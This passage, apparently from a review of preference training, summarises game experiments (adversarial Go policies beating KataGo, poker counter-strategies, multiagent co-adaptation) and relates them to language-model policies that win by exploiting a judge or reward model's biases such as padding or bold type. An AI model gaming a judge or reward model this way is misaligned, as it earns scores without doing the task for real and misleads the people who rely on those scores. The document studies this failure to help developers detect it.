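Tiapkin and colleagues may have chosen the right settings, but their final comparisons include only the selected models, so we can't tell whether a discarded one would have done better. To check, a developer could keep the best few settings for each method and compare the resulting models with one of similar strength, as Calandriello and colleagues did when they chose stopping points by wins over a score-trained model. If the ranking changed, the SFT model would have been a poor basis for selection.

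## Experiments in games: policies that beat one opponent and lose to others

In a game, the rules decide who wins, so a program can't raise its win rate by impressing a judge. If it beats one opponent almost every time but loses to players that opponent would easily beat, it must be exploiting something about that opponent. Comparisons between language models rarely support this conclusion so clearly, because a response can win just because the judge favors padding or bold type.

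### A Go program that loses to beginners

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and it combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead from the current position. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's latest network and trained a new program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

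Their first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest network playing without search, which they estimate is as strong as a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. For much of its training, the adversary also won more than 90% of games against an earlier network, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's development. But as it continued to train against the latest network, its win rate against the earlier one fell to about 22%. If strength were a single scale, a program that nearly always beats the stronger network would beat the weaker one at least as often. The earlier network was also easy to beat, since without search it lost every game to a program that placed stones at random.

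The adversary won because KataGo's network passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained with, a player scores nothing for territory that still contains enemy stones. The network passed while its territory still contained the adversary's stray stones. The adversary then passed too and won on points. In a sample of 250 games, the network made this mistake 247 times, always estimating its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were lost and remove them, so the exploit depends on the scoring rules as well as the opponent. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

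They then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It led KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captured it. KataGo often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the corrected network when the network played without search. It also won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched with ten million position visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players.

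A novice on the research team beat both adversaries. The second also played over 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness with rings. Without further training, the second adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against another bot based on KataGo. A gain that carries over to a second opponent can therefore still come from exploiting a fault that both opponents share. Two SFT models that imitated the same teacher could also share faults.

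### Defending against known attacks

KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. The second adversary then almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against a version of KataGo that made 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries overcame all of them:

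- **More practice positions.** A December 2023 version of KataGo, with over twice as much of the developer's defensive training, lost 91% of games to an adversary that used a new trick unrelated to rings.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon beat each adversary more than 95% of the time, but a separately trained one won 81% of games against the final version.
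- **A different network design.** A program built on a vision transformer lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack.

More search helped the defender in some cases. The adversary that won 81% of games against a defender making 512 visits per move won only 4% when the defender made 4,096. Another adversary still won 42% when the defender made 65,536 visits.

Much like a policy trained against a fixed reference, the defenders learned to beat the attacks they had met, but not close variants that a human would find equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, whereas finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. They suspect that self-play contributed to the original weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. So replacing a fixed reference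 with the current policy doesn't guarantee a policy without such weaknesses.

### The price of exploiting one poker player

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built a counter-strategy to each of seven programs for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, then played each one against all seven programs. For each program, they typically recorded five million hands, modeled its play from how often it chose each action, and computed the best response to that model in a simplified version of the game.

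They also computed a more cautious response to each program, by assuming that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the response most. The cautious response is the strategy c that maximises

p·u(c, m) + (1 − p)·minₜ u(c, t)

where u is the average winnings, m is the model and t is any strategy the opponent could use. When p is 1, this gives the best response to the model. As p approaches 0, it gives an equilibrium strategy, which protects against the worst case and ignores the model. For any p between 0 and 1, no strategy with an equally good worst case can win more against the model, because its total would then be higher. Johanson and colleagues chose p for each program so that, in the simplified game, the worst case was about 100 units below equilibrium play. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses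 750.

The table gives winnings in these units. The "others" are the six remaining programs and a near-equilibrium player. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Target program | Best response against target | Best response against others | Cautious response against target | Cautious response against others | Near-equilibrium player against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
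| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 | 17 |

Every best response beat its target program but lost to the other programs on average. The best response to A60, a very poor player, won the most from its target and lost the most to the other programs. A60 lost to the near-equilibrium player but beat all six best responses to other programs. A strategy that exploits one opponent well can therefore lose even to a bad player whose faults differ from that opponent's.

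The cautious responses all beat the other players on average. They gave up much of the winnings from A60 and A80, but still won six or seven times as much from those two as the near-equilibrium player did. From the other five targets, they won between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much. Against the S programs, caution cost almost nothing. (It even did slightly better against S1239, which is possible because the best responses were exact only for the model in the simplified game.)

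S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, rather like two checkpoints of one language model. The best response to S1399 won 75 units from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 did. With the same switch, the cautious responses won only about 5% less.

Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a little of the winnings against the target opponent greatly reduced the worst-case loss. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) reports a similar trade-off against an opponent that called too often. One cautious response kept 46% of the best response's gain and was only 6% as exploitable. But against an opponent with only mild faults, cautious responses gained almost nothing, and the best response was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison.

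In the poker experiments, each best response beat its target by more than the near-equilibrium player did, as a policy overfitted to its opponent should. The summariser that Munos and colleagues trained only against the SFT model had no such advantage over its own target.

### Partners from another training run

A policy can also come to depend too much on a partner that is learning at the same time. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds where each agent could see only part of the map. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired agents from separate runs. The table shows each pair's combined reward.

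| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss | Loss after training with varied partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, second map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, third map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | None |

(For the second map, Lanctot and colleagues list losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match their average rewards. The percentages here follow from the rewards.)

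In laser tag, an agent scores by tagging the other, so a lower combined reward means that the agents made fewer tags, not that one beat the other. The experiment therefore measures how much an agent relies on a familiar partner's habits, which is not quite the same as exploiting an opponent. Still, the agents developed this reliance even though both kept changing during training, and the separate runs differed only in their random seeds.

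To reduce this reliance on familiar partners, Lanctot and colleagues trained agents in ten levels above a random player. Each level learned to play against a mixture of policies from the levels below. On the third map, this raised the reward with unfamiliar partners from 5.7 to 15.9 and lowered the reward with familiar ones only from 20.2 to 18.7. In the path-finding game, where agents already relied little on familiar partners, it lowered the reward with those partners from 108.7 to 90.2.

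The problem nearly disappeared in the two games that needed little coordination, presumably because each agent's best actions hardly depended on what the other did. Language training may resemble those games more than laser tag, since the reference model's answer does not affect what the policy can write.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

KataGo reacted to its opponent's moves, and in one game the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring. A reference model never receives the policy's answer as input, so the policy can't lead it into a mistake and can only exploit mistakes it would have made anyway.

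An opponent that doesn't react can still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, paper always beats someone who only plays rock, because the rules make the best move depend on the opponent's move. When a language model is trained against a reference model, the best answer to a prompt can depend on the reference's answer only through the judge's comparison. If the judge scores every answer on a single scale, the best answer is the same whatever the reference's answer is.

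Unlike the reference, the judge reads the policy's answer and can be misled by it. In this respect, a frozen reward model resembles KataGo's frozen network more than the SFT model does. If the resemblance holds, adding known tricks to the reward model's training data would protect it against those tricks but not new ones.

The Go adversaries also had more freedom than a policy in preference training. They started from random weights and were not penalized for playing differently from KataGo. A policy in preference training usually starts as a copy of its opponent, and the KL penalty discourages it from moving far away, so it is less likely to find a strange strategy that wins only against one model.

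KataGo shows that even a strong opponent can have exploitable faults. Developers who replaced a poor SFT model with a better one would remove the easy wins over refusals and two-line answers, but the better model could have faults of its own. Even so, stronger opponents are often harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that in Liar's Poker, a game of bidding and bluffing, agents trained to exploit one fixed version of a program earned about one point per round against an early version and less against later ones.

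A developer could build a table like the poker one for language models by taking several SFT models with different faults, training a policy against each, and comparing every policy with every reference. If one reference were weak, all the policies would do well against it. If the policies had learned opponent-specific tricks, each would do unusually well against its own reference, as the poker best responses did. Repeating the comparisons with a second judge would show whether those tricks depended on the first judge's errors.
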